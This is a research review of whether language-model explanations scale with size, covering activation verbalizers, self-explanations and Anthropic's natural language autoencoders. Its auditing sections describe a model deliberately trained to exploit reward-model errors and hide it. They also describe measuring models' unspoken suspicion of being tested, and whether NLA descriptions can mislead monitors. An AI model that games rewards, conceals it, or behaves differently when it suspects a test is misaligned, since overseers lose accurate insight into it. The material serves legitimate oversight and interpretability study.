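Guide Labs trained models across a thousandfold range of computing power and measured four properties: how accurately the module detects concepts, how distinct the known and discovered concepts are, how much of each prediction passes through the module, and how well the learned concepts match their human labels. All four improved with scale. The first two depended most on the number of parameters, while agreement with human labels depended more on the amount of training data. An 8-billion-parameter model came close to the values predicted from much smaller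 models on three properties and did better than predicted on the fourth.

This is some evidence that larger models need not be harder to explain, but it comes from the company that designed both the models and the measures. The measures are also specific to the concept module, so they can't be compared with simulation or fuzzing scores. The list of 33,000 human concepts is fixed, so anything else a larger model learns has to go into the discovered concepts or the remainder, and a person or an explainer model would still have to work out what it means.

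### Other kinds of explanation

Studies of other methods report flat or rising trends, but they measure different things. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, people looked at example images and judged which new images would activate a unit. They gave more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine vision models. Participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and larger models and training sets made little or no difference. Performance dropped sharply on a harder version of the task.

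The finding that larger models became neither clearer nor more confusing can still be consistent with the split that Dravid and colleagues describe, which they also found in vision models. They showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a neuron and asked whether the images shared a single visual feature. As the models grew, the share of neurons that passed this test rose for Rosetta Neurons and fell for the others, so an average over both groups could stay the same. With about 85 units per model, the human study would also have had trouble detecting a small change.

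LIME, which explains a single prediction instead of an internal unit, gives yet another result. It removes different words from a text, records how the model's prediction changes, and estimates how much each word contributed. *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (2024) applied it to classifiers of several sizes and used two measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the words LIME rates most important are removed. Intersection over union measures how much those words overlap with the ones people chose as reasons for the answer. If LIME picks four words, people pick three, and two are the same, then two of the five distinct words are shared, and the score is 0.4.

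Comprehensiveness was highest for the largest model on all three datasets, while agreement with people stayed almost constant. So LIME seemed to be more accurate at identifying the words that mattered to larger models, but those words were no closer to the ones people would have chosen. Part of the increase in comprehensiveness may arise because a model that is more certain of its answer can lose more confidence when words are removed. The trend also varied with the type of text. On one dataset, comprehensiveness rose with size for pairs of sentences that contradicted each other, but on another there was no consistent pattern.

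These results are compatible with the fall in neuron scores. LIME uses only the input and the prediction, so it doesn't depend on how a larger model arranges its concepts internally. The human study did examine internal units, but in vision models, and it used example images instead of written explanations.

Researchers can also explain a circuit, a group of components that work together on a task. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) examined how models identify the indirect object of a sentence, such as the person who receives a gift. Models of very different sizes used similar algorithms, though the components involved varied. An explanation of the algorithm in a small model might therefore apply to a larger one, even if an explanation of a single neuron would not. This can work only for tasks that the small model can already do, because otherwise it has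 no circuit to explain.

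## Does it help more to be similar to the subject than to be stronger?

Similarity to the subject matters more than strength when an explainer reads activations directly and has had little training in translating them. In the main experiment on this question, a model with 8 billion parameters explained its own activations much better than a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family did. Most of the smaller model's advantage seems to come from sharing an internal format with the subject. With enough training in translation, other models can explain a subject almost as well as it explains itself, and larger ones may even do better.

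Prompted explainers receive only texts with the active tokens marked, so there is no obvious reason why resembling the subject would help them. An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to take an activation itself as input and describe it in words. Resemblance could matter a great deal for a verbalizer, because the same list of numbers can represent quite different things in two models.

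### Giving the explainer an activation to read

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, by Li, Guo and colleagues at Transluce and MIT, tests the privileged access hypothesis, which is that a model trained to explain its own internals does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. The subject stays fixed while a copy of it is trained, so the explainer is a modified copy of the subject rather than the same model.

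A language model turns each token of its prompt into a list of numbers, an embedding, before the first layer. Li and colleagues replace one embedding in the explainer's prompt with the vector they want explained. The prompt is a question such as "What does … mean at layer 12?", with the vector at the "…", and the explainer learns to write the description. The vectors come from the subject's residual stream, which begins with the embeddings, so they enter the explainer at the same kind of place they came from. In early experiments, explainers had trouble with vectors from other parts of the subject.

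If the explainer's activations are longer than the subject's, the vector doesn't fit. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers in each activation and Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192. The researchers therefore add a matrix Π for each layer of the subject, and the explainer receives Πv instead of v. Training adjusts Π and the explainer together to minimise the average of

−log p(E | Πv, layer)

where E is the correct description of v. The matrix starts with random values. For the 70B model, the researchers also tried a better start, in which they first chose Π to minimise

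‖h − Πg‖

where g is the subject's activation at a token and h is the explainer's activation at the same token. This pre-trained projection makes the subject's activations look as much like the explainer's own as a matrix can.

The main subject was Llama 3.1 8B. The explainers trained on its sparse autoencoder features, about 131,000 per layer, with existing Neuronpedia descriptions as the correct answers. The test covered 1,550 held-out features and two kinds of vector that no explainer had trained on. One kind was the full activation at a token, which mixes many features. The other was the difference between the activations from two prompts that differ in a single fact.

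The researchers can compute a simulation score for any of these vectors by treating it as a feature whose true activation at each token is its dot product with the subject's activation there. For held-out features, GPT-4.1-mini also rated how well each description matched the one on Neuronpedia. The table gives both measures multiplied by 100.

| Explainer | Features: match with label | Features: simulation | Full activations: simulation | Differences: simulation |
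|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the subject) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Label of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
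| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

On full activations, the subject scored 49.7 and its close relatives almost as much, while the 70B model scored only 33.8 even with the better projection. Copying the label of the most similar training feature scored higher than the 70B model, and so did the 8B model with no training, at 43.3. The 8B score is inflated, however, because the researchers inserted each vector at five strengths and kept the best description.

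On held-out features, by contrast, the 70B model with the pre-trained projection tied with the subject on simulation (45.2 and 45.1) and trailed by only 2 points on matching the labels. The subject's advantage therefore depends heavily on what is being explained. An outside model can learn to describe the kind of vector it has trained on, but it describes new kinds much less well.

### Self-knowledge or a shared format?

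Li and colleagues attribute the differences to how similar the explainer's activations are to the subject's. One of their two measures of similarity is whether a feature of the subject is active at the same tokens in both models. By this measure, similarity was 94% for Llama 3 8B, 89% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 54% for the 70B model with its pre-trained projection, and 0.1% for Qwen3 8B. The explainers' scores on full activations follow the same order.

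The correlation is based on only four explainers, and the figure for Qwen is hard to interpret. Nothing makes two separately trained models put the same information in the same positions, so directly comparing their activations will give a similarity near zero even if the models are alike in other ways. Qwen still learned to describe held-out features fairly well.

The two versions of the 70B model are better evidence. They are equally strong, have equal knowledge of the subject, and differ only in the starting point for the translation. Yet the version with the pre-trained projection scored 33.8 on full activations, and the other scored 12.6. A good part of any advantage the subject has in explaining itself must therefore come from not needing a translation.

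*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes the same point as an objection. A model already works in its own format, while any other model first has to align with it, so the result follows from the architecture and isn't evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. This is a fair objection to calling the advantage self-knowledge, but it matters less to someone who only wants good explanations, because having to translate is still a disadvantage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that verbalizers trained from a copy of the subject usually work better than those trained from another model. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders also start from copies.

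Qwen's disadvantage is largest when training data is scarce. With 1,024 features per layer, 0.8% of the full set, the subject reached 89% of its final score on full activations, while Qwen reached 46% of its final score, which was itself much lower. On the simulation score for held-out features, the subject reached 80% of its final score and Qwen 24%. Training on the full set mostly closed the gap for features, leaving Qwen less than 5 points behind on that score. We would expect this if Qwen had been learning to translate, but the gap for full activations stayed wide.

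Translation may not need new descriptions at all. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a verbalizer for the features of one model and then applies it to another through an adapter with a single layer, A(h) = Wh + b, fitted to align the activations of the two models at similar relative depths. A feature is a direction d that adds to an activation, so the adapter maps it to the change it causes:

A(h + d) − A(h) = Wd

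The constant b cancels out. Fitting W and b requires running both models, but it doesn't require any explained features from the second one.

### Was the comparison fair to the larger model?

The 70B model's training may have put it at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues retrained all the weights of most explainers, but for the 70B model they used only low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which keeps the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The subject did just as well with LoRA (50.6 on full activations), so the method doesn't hold back a model reading its own format, but it could easily hold back a model that has to learn a new one.

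The method also applied to the projection, and a random matrix that can change only by a low-rank correction stays mostly random. This may be why the 70B model with a random projection did worse than Qwen, whose projection could change freely. The 12.6 is therefore a poor estimate of what a 70B explainer can do, and the 33.8 may also be too low. Qwen never had a pre-trained projection, which may explain some of its deficit. The missing test would use a large explainer with a pre-trained projection, full fine-tuning, and some full activations among its training examples.

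The labels are another weakness, because they come from an automated pipeline that makes mistakes. The researchers inspected 100 descriptions that GPT-4.1-mini had rated as completely wrong, and attributed only about 27 to the explainer alone and more than 40 to poor labels. For a feature active on phrases like "rather than", the label was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes", while the trained explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts. The labels had a simulation score of 43.3, slightly below the 45.1 of the explainer trained on them.

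All the explainers learned from the same labels, so errors in those labels should lower every score without changing the ranking much. But the simulator also learned from Neuronpedia labels and may work best with descriptions in their style, so the absolute scores are less reliable than the ranking.

A smaller experiment used Gemma 2 9B as the subject and measured only how well explanations matched existing labels. Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.5, barely above the 33.1 from copying the label of a similar feature, and Gemma itself scored 43.5. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma, which was trained further to follow requests, scored highest at 57.1. It differs slightly from the subject, so here extra ability mattered more than being identical to the subject. With Llama as the subject, though, instruction tuning had made little difference on this measure and slightly lowered the others. The best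 explainer may be a more capable model closely related to the subject, at least when its activations are still close to the subject's.

None of these tests has a small model explaining a much larger one. The Gemma experiment pairs an 8B model with a 9B one, and the only large difference in size is between the 70B model and the 8B model it explains. The results show that a stronger model can explain the subject less well than the subject explains itself, but not how badly a weaker model would do.

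### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Feature descriptions show what information a vector carries. Li and colleagues also trained explainers to predict what happens when someone intervenes on the subject. The correct answers for these tasks come from running the subject, so poor labels aren't a problem.

The first task uses activation patching. The subject reads a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", with a list of possible answers. The researchers replace its activation at one token, across a block of layers, with the average activation from a run on a different prompt, such as "Rome is the capital of". The explainer receives the text, the location and the inserted vector, and predicts whether the answer changes and what it will be.

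The second task is input ablation. The subject answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "The answer is B", and the explainer has to predict what the subject would answer without the hint. The explainer receives only text, not activations. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were entirely correct.

| Subject | Explainer | Patching | Input ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
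| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | 41.7 | 56.7 |

On both tasks, each model explained itself better than the other model did. Llama predicted its own answers better than Qwen predicted them, even though Qwen was the stronger explainer overall, so for these two models, being the same model as the subject mattered more than being stronger. The advantage didn't appear without training. Untrained Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the answer changed in about half of them.

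Much of this advantage doesn't come from reading activations. As a control, the researchers trained Qwen on the patching task without giving it the inserted vector. It still predicted 59.9% of its own outcomes, more than Llama predicted for Qwen with the vector. Llama without the vector scored 45.2 on itself, more than Qwen scored on Llama with it. The vector added about 4 points to each model's score on itself, while Qwen's lead over Llama was 10 points and Llama's lead over Qwen was 7.

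A copy of the subject has a simpler source of information in its own answers, which tend to match the subject's. A fine-tuned Qwen can predict how Qwen answers a question without the hint by relying largely on what it would answer itself. Llama would have to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong and how. This could explain why the lead was largest, at 25 points, on a task with no activation to read. It doesn't explain why Llama's lead on the same task was only 7 points.

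### Can a small explainer read a larger subject?

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It uses one language model to read activations from several others, with a separate adapter for each subject. Each adapter is a small network that turns one activation into 64 vectors, which take the place of words in the explainer's prompt.

The first stage of training changes only the adapter, so that the explainer can reconstruct the text given to the subject, up to the token in question. The second stage trains the adapter together with a low-rank correction to the explainer, on about 950,000 questions about such texts. The questions cover things like a person's profession, the tone of a comment or the gist of a passage. The explainer isn't given the text, so any specific detail in its answer has to come from the activation or from guessing.

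The test has 1,500 questions. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one in the same order, and BERTScore measures how similar the two are in meaning.

| Subject | Explainer | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 4B | 0.254 | 0.344 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | 0.266 | 0.354 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 4B | 0.269 | 0.355 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Qwen3 4B | 0.299 | 0.377 |
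| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B | 0.296 | 0.388 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.286 | 0.379 |

The 4B explainer did best with the largest subject, a 34-billion-parameter model from another family. It scored higher on that model than on itself, though the researchers trained the version that explains itself with an older, weaker recipe. The subject's size is only part of the reason, since the explainer did better on Llama 3.1 8B than on the larger Gemma 3 12B.

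This is encouraging for small explainers, but the questions are easy. They concern the contents of texts of at most 64 tokens, which a 4B model could understand if it saw them. A larger subject may simply keep more of the text in each activation. The test doesn't include anything that the 34B model can work out but the 4B model can't, which is where a weak explainer would be most likely to fail. There is also no result for the 34B model reading itself, so we don't know how much the 4B explainer missed.

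As its own explainer, Gemma 3 12B reached an average prediction loss of 1.60, compared with 1.66 for the 4B explainer, which needed less than half the computing time per round of training. Losses are not strictly comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently, as Gemma and Qwen do, but the gap looks small for an explainer a third of the subject's size.

The rows for Llama 3.1 8B compare similarity with strength directly. When Llama explained itself, it beat the 4B Qwen explainer by 0.012 on ROUGE-L (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.022). The 14B Qwen explainer scored 0.022 higher than the 4B, which put it 0.010 ahead of Llama. That lead is small, and the paper gives no confidence interval for it, so it may be due to chance. But similarity clearly did not give as large an advantage here as it did in Li and colleagues' test of full activations.

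The amount and kind of training probably explain the difference. The explainers in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* had never trained on full activations, while those in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* trained on hundreds of thousands of them and also had a more flexible adapter than a single matrix. With that much training, an explainer that is a different model from the subject can apparently learn most of what a copy of the subject starts with.

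An explainer that differs from the subject still does somewhat worse on precise details. On questions about facts, Llama reading itself scored 0.295 on ROUGE-L and the 4B Qwen explainer scored 0.265, but the Qwen explainer was slightly ahead on questions about tone, topic and gist. Small translation errors may change a name or date without changing the general topic. Scores on fact questions also improved most clearly with a larger explainer.

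All these verbalizers are still unreliable. Two judge models compared samples of 50 answers per task with the original texts. On fact questions, they rated 64 to 70% of the answers as at least partly right about the topic, but only 24 to 30% as at least partly right about the details. One answer described Lebanese forces moving into a refugee camp, when the text was about Syria pulling its forces back from parts of Lebanon. A difference of 0.01 between two explainers matters little when both get the details wrong in most answers.

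### When models explain their own behaviour

Models can also explain their own answers in words, without receiving an activation as input. Researchers test these self-explanations by checking whether they help predict the model's other answers. A self-explanation can pass this test without describing anything inside the model. For example, if a model says it rejected a loan because of the applicant's income, and its answer changes when the income changes, the explanation is useful but doesn't show how the model represents income or which features are involved. Results from these tests are therefore only indirect evidence about explanations of internals.

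Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain each one. A second model then had to predict the first model's answer about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

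For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% gains 9 of the 30 possible percentage points, so the score is 30%. Across the 18 models, the score ranged from 11% to 37%.

The test for privileged access replaced each self-explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family. It used the three strongest models in each family.

| Family of the model explained | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference (points) |
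|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Mayne and colleagues report that self-explanations were better for every model family, even when the outside model was stronger. The advantage was small, though. An outside explanation gave 88% to 95% of the benefit of the model's own, so most of the benefit comes from good sense about the case, which any capable model can supply. Part of the remaining difference may come from the model's written reasoning, which an outside model doesn't see. The Gemma models don't write out such reasoning, and their self-explanations had the smallest advantage.

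The outside models also had no chance to study the subject. Each explained its own answer, which happened to match the subject's. A fairer comparison would use an outside model trained on the subject's past behaviour, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) does. It trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to predict how their own and each other's answers change when the input changes, using the same data for both models. In both cases, the outside model predicted the subject as well as the subject predicted itself.

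This conflicts with the input-ablation result, which came from almost the same pair of models. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. An explainer can predict its own answer to a multiple-choice question by starting to answer it, but it can't so easily simulate a long conversation in advance. *Would this change your answer?* notes that earlier results with hints are also mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists another negative result. Song and colleagues found that models are no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, than at predicting another model's.

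Larger models often explain their own behaviour better, but the trend is uneven. In Mayne and colleagues' study, scores rose steadily with size for the Qwen 3 models, tended to rise for Gemma 3, and showed no clear trend for the commercial models. Of the smallest Qwen model's explanations, 15% led every predictor to the wrong answer, compared with 7% for the largest Qwen model and 8% for GPT-5.2.

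Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found a stronger trend with a different test. A model classifies a text, for instance a film review as negative. It is then asked to make the smallest edit that would change its verdict, and it classifies the edited text. The explanation counts as faithful if the verdict flips. Across ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, size and flip rate had a rank correlation of 0.87, and each doubling in size added an average of about 12 percentage points to the flip rate.

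Most of the gains were among the smaller models. Averaged over three ways of prompting, the flip rate for film reviews rose from 4% with the 1B Llama model to 90% with the 8B one, and was 89% with the 70B one. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the rate still rose from 63% to 89% between 8B and 70B. The Qwen models did not improve on either task between 32B and 72B.

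A flip doesn't require much self-knowledge either. Any competent writer can turn a negative review into a positive one, and any competent classifier will then change its verdict. The study has no condition in which one model edits the text and another classifies it, so the trend may mostly reflect general skill with language. Kalyvas and colleagues warn against treating these explanations as direct access to a model's internal reasoning. They also found that asking a model to name the decisive words first made its edits look more like human reasoning but did not consistently make them better at changing the verdict.

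Self-explanation also makes the effect of size harder to interpret, because the same model is both subject and explainer. A larger model may be better at explaining and also harder, or easier, to explain. A rising score combines the two effects, and only tests that pair explainers and subjects of different sizes can separate them.

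## What happens when a frontier model's own copy explains it?

A copy of a frontier model can learn to describe the model's activations in readable English, and its descriptions have helped auditors find things they would otherwise have missed. The descriptions are more reliable about general themes than about details, many of which are false. In the results so far, quality doesn't change consistently with model size. Those results can't isolate the effect of either model's size, because the explainer and the model it explains are the same size.

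The method is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applied it to three Claude models: Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and the much more capable Opus 4.6.

### From an activation to text and back

An NLA has two parts, and both start as copies of the subject. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the subject's layers up to the one the activation came from, and it estimates the activation from the description alone.

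Call the activation h, the description z and the estimate AR(z). Training reduces the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

over a large number of activations. Nobody has to supply a correct description, so the researchers can train on any text. The verbalizers in the previous section needed labelled features, or questions with known answers.

Both copies need initial training. Without it, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because a language model's ordinary training never includes its own middle-layer activations in place of a word. The researchers first have Claude Opus 4.5 read a snippet of text and list the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the summary. At this stage, the descriptions imitate Claude's guesses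 about another model's processing, and those guesses are based only on the text.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that help the reconstructor come closer to the real activation. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. The reconstruction goal doesn't require readable text, so a penalty for drifting too far from the warmed-up model helps keep the descriptions readable. In some early runs without the warm-up, the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction improved.

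The researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. If all vectors have length 1, the error depends only on the angle between the estimate and the real activation. An estimate that is 22 degrees off has a squared error of 2(1 − cos 22°), or about 0.15. If the activations' average squared distance from h̄ is 0.5, that gives an FVE of 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

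The warm-up typically brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The increase was about the same for each doubling of the number of training steps.

### Do larger models get better descriptions?

FVE compares vectors, so it doesn't directly show whether a description is informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used five tests in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain, such as a user trait that the model could infer from the conversation. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, though some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A model that read only the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are useful for comparing NLAs but don't show that NLAs reveal anything the text doesn't.

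The Opus NLA scored highest on four of the five tests, but its FVE was lower throughout than that of either Haiku model. Whether the most capable model had the best NLA therefore depends on the measure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading the results as a comparison across scale, because the three NLAs had different training budgets and settings.

Even with equal training, the explainer and the subject would change together, so only a mixed pairing, such as a Haiku verbalizer for Opus activations, could separate their effects.

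The NLAs that the researchers released for open models have the same limitation. *NLA Models*, kitft's download page, lists a verbalizer of 71 billion parameters and a reconstructor of 47 billion for Llama 3.3 70B, and parts of 12 and 8 billion for Gemma 3 12B. In both cases, the two parts together are about 1.7 times the size of the model they explain.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested the released NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. On its prompts, FVE rose with model size, whereas among the Claude models, the most capable had the lowest FVE. The four models tested come from three families, and the test used only a few prompts, so neither ordering is good evidence of an effect of size.

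The same study tested whether the verbalizers follow arithmetic on activations. For an analogy such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", the researchers took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and checked whether the description mentioned "queen". At the best token position, 80 to 87% of each model's descriptions named the right word, with no sign of a large difference between 7 and 70 billion parameters. At the very end of the prompt, only the Llama 70B NLA named the word reliably, in 87% of descriptions. This could be because the larger subject carries the word further through the prompt, not because its copy is a better explainer.

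### False details

The descriptions often contain plainly false claims about the text. In one example, a description mentioned a particular source that the text, about Korean historical records, did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 split the Opus NLA's descriptions into separate claims and check each against the text. About 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity and 24% of claims about more specific details. Most of the false claims were still related to the text's subject.

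The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reinforcement learning continued, while the quality of the writing declined. Claims repeated in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers give more weight to repeated themes than to single statements.

They also ran the rewording test for hidden codes described earlier. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drops did not grow with training. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text, though the test does not show whether the descriptions are true.

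### What auditors gained

Anthropic has used NLAs in safety audits of Opus 4.6 and of the later Claude Mythos Preview. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and descriptions of activations from early in the prompt already referred to the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

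The auditing benchmark is a more systematic test. It uses a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers trained to exploit errors in a reward model, which scores answers during training. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study listing 52 such errors, including a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of the model's odd behaviour.

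Anthropic reports that auditing agents without access to the subject's training data succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The NLA mainly helped agents connect the subject's odd behaviours to the reward model. It did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. Agents that could search the documents from the first stage of training did well by search alone, and the NLA did not improve their results.

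The test may have been easier than a real audit because the researchers trained the NLA at the layer where earlier work had found that this subject represents reward-model errors. Explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned particular quirks but not the reward model. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

The verbalizer also started as a copy of the subject, so its own weights contained what the subject had learned about the fictional study. It may have named the study partly from that knowledge and not only from the activation. This matters little to an auditor who wants to uncover the secret, but it makes the explanation weaker evidence of what the subject was representing at a given moment.

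Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. According to Anthropic, such signs appeared in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can observe the model's suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved as expected. It rose when they pushed the subject's activations towards the idea of being tested, and it fell or stayed level when they made the prompts more realistic. They use the percentages to compare situations, not as the probability that the model believes it is being tested.

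The computation required limits how widely auditors can use the method. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Each activation then needs its own description of several hundred tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. On one blackmail test, they sampled 50 tokens per response and mostly missed the short passage in which the model openly stated its suspicion.

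### Can a false description rebuild an activation?

Researchers who repeated the training on Qwen2.5 7B in summer 2026 found that an activation can be rebuilt almost as well from a mostly false description as from a more accurate one. They trained one NLA in the ordinary way. For another, they told Claude to make every statement in the warm-up summaries false. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether the claims in the NLAs' descriptions fitted the text.

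| Warm-up summaries | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm-up | Plausible claims after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false warm-up ended with an FVE only 0.02 below the ordinary NLA's, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA less truthful. Both models were rewarded for reconstructing the activation, and the truth of their claims had little effect on that reward.

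This is probably because the reconstructor needs only a few correct pieces of information. Even Claude's deliberately false summaries usually quoted the last words of the text correctly. Using only the final paragraph of the ordinary summaries, which describes the end of the text, still gave an FVE of 0.67. Another NLA that started by trying to quote the last 64 tokens also reached 0.67, though its descriptions looked quite different.

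Training did remove text that was useless for reconstruction. The researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-up summary, and the sentence disappeared within 100 steps. Because it was the same in every summary, it took up space without helping to tell activations apart. A false statement can still help if it varies regularly with the activation.

These results come from a single 7B model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used for its Qwen NLA. The Opus 4.6 NLA made many more true claims despite a lower FVE of 0.61, so a larger explainer may write more truthful descriptions even when it doesn't reconstruct better. However, the two studies used different judges and training data, and the Opus descriptions could be longer, so the comparison doesn't show that size caused the difference.

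*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how well reconstruction separates true descriptions from false ones, again with a Qwen2.5 7B NLA. In each comparison, the reconstructor turned two descriptions into activations, and the description whose reconstruction was closer to the real activation won. The right description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations. But when a model changed a single claim in it, for example "trademark" to "copyright", the original beat the altered version only 60.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 47 to 73%), which is compatible with guessing.

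Light rewording of a description affected the reconstruction more than making one of its claims false. The reconstructed activation was typically about 22 degrees from the real one. Making one claim false increased this error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. Using the description of a different conversation increased it by almost 24 degrees.

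This test assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the NLA's original description is true. If the original claim was false, the test compared two false claims, and even a perfect judge of truth would have had no reason to prefer the original. Given how few claims were plausible in the other Qwen experiment, this may have happened often. Such cases could pull the result towards 50%, so the test may underestimate how well reconstruction detects false claims. Denamganaï also tested only claims about the text, so his results don't show how well the method works for claims about the model's plans or beliefs.

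In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a philosophical argument about those claims, without testing any models. They imagine a two-part description of an activation. One part lists apologetic words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and the other claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The word list may be enough to identify the activation. The second part describes what the state does, but the reconstructor can recover the activation without it. A false claim that moved the reconstructor's estimate by the same amount as the true one would receive the same reward.

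To test a claim about what a model's internal state does, a researcher has to intervene on that state. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Earlier research had found a feature for Texas that was active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer probably would not have changed in that way.

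Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran some interventions of this kind. In one, the prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but also contained a note that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the description of an activation so that even numbers brought a penalty, then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two reconstructions to the subject's activation, odd answers became much more common. They see this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the answer, but argue that it could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

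They apply the same reasoning to tests for suspicion. An activation that represents an artificial prompt or the format of a benchmark would also differ between tests and real conversations, and would probably change when someone made the prompt more realistic. Describing the activation as suspicion could therefore be wrong even if the measure changed as expected.

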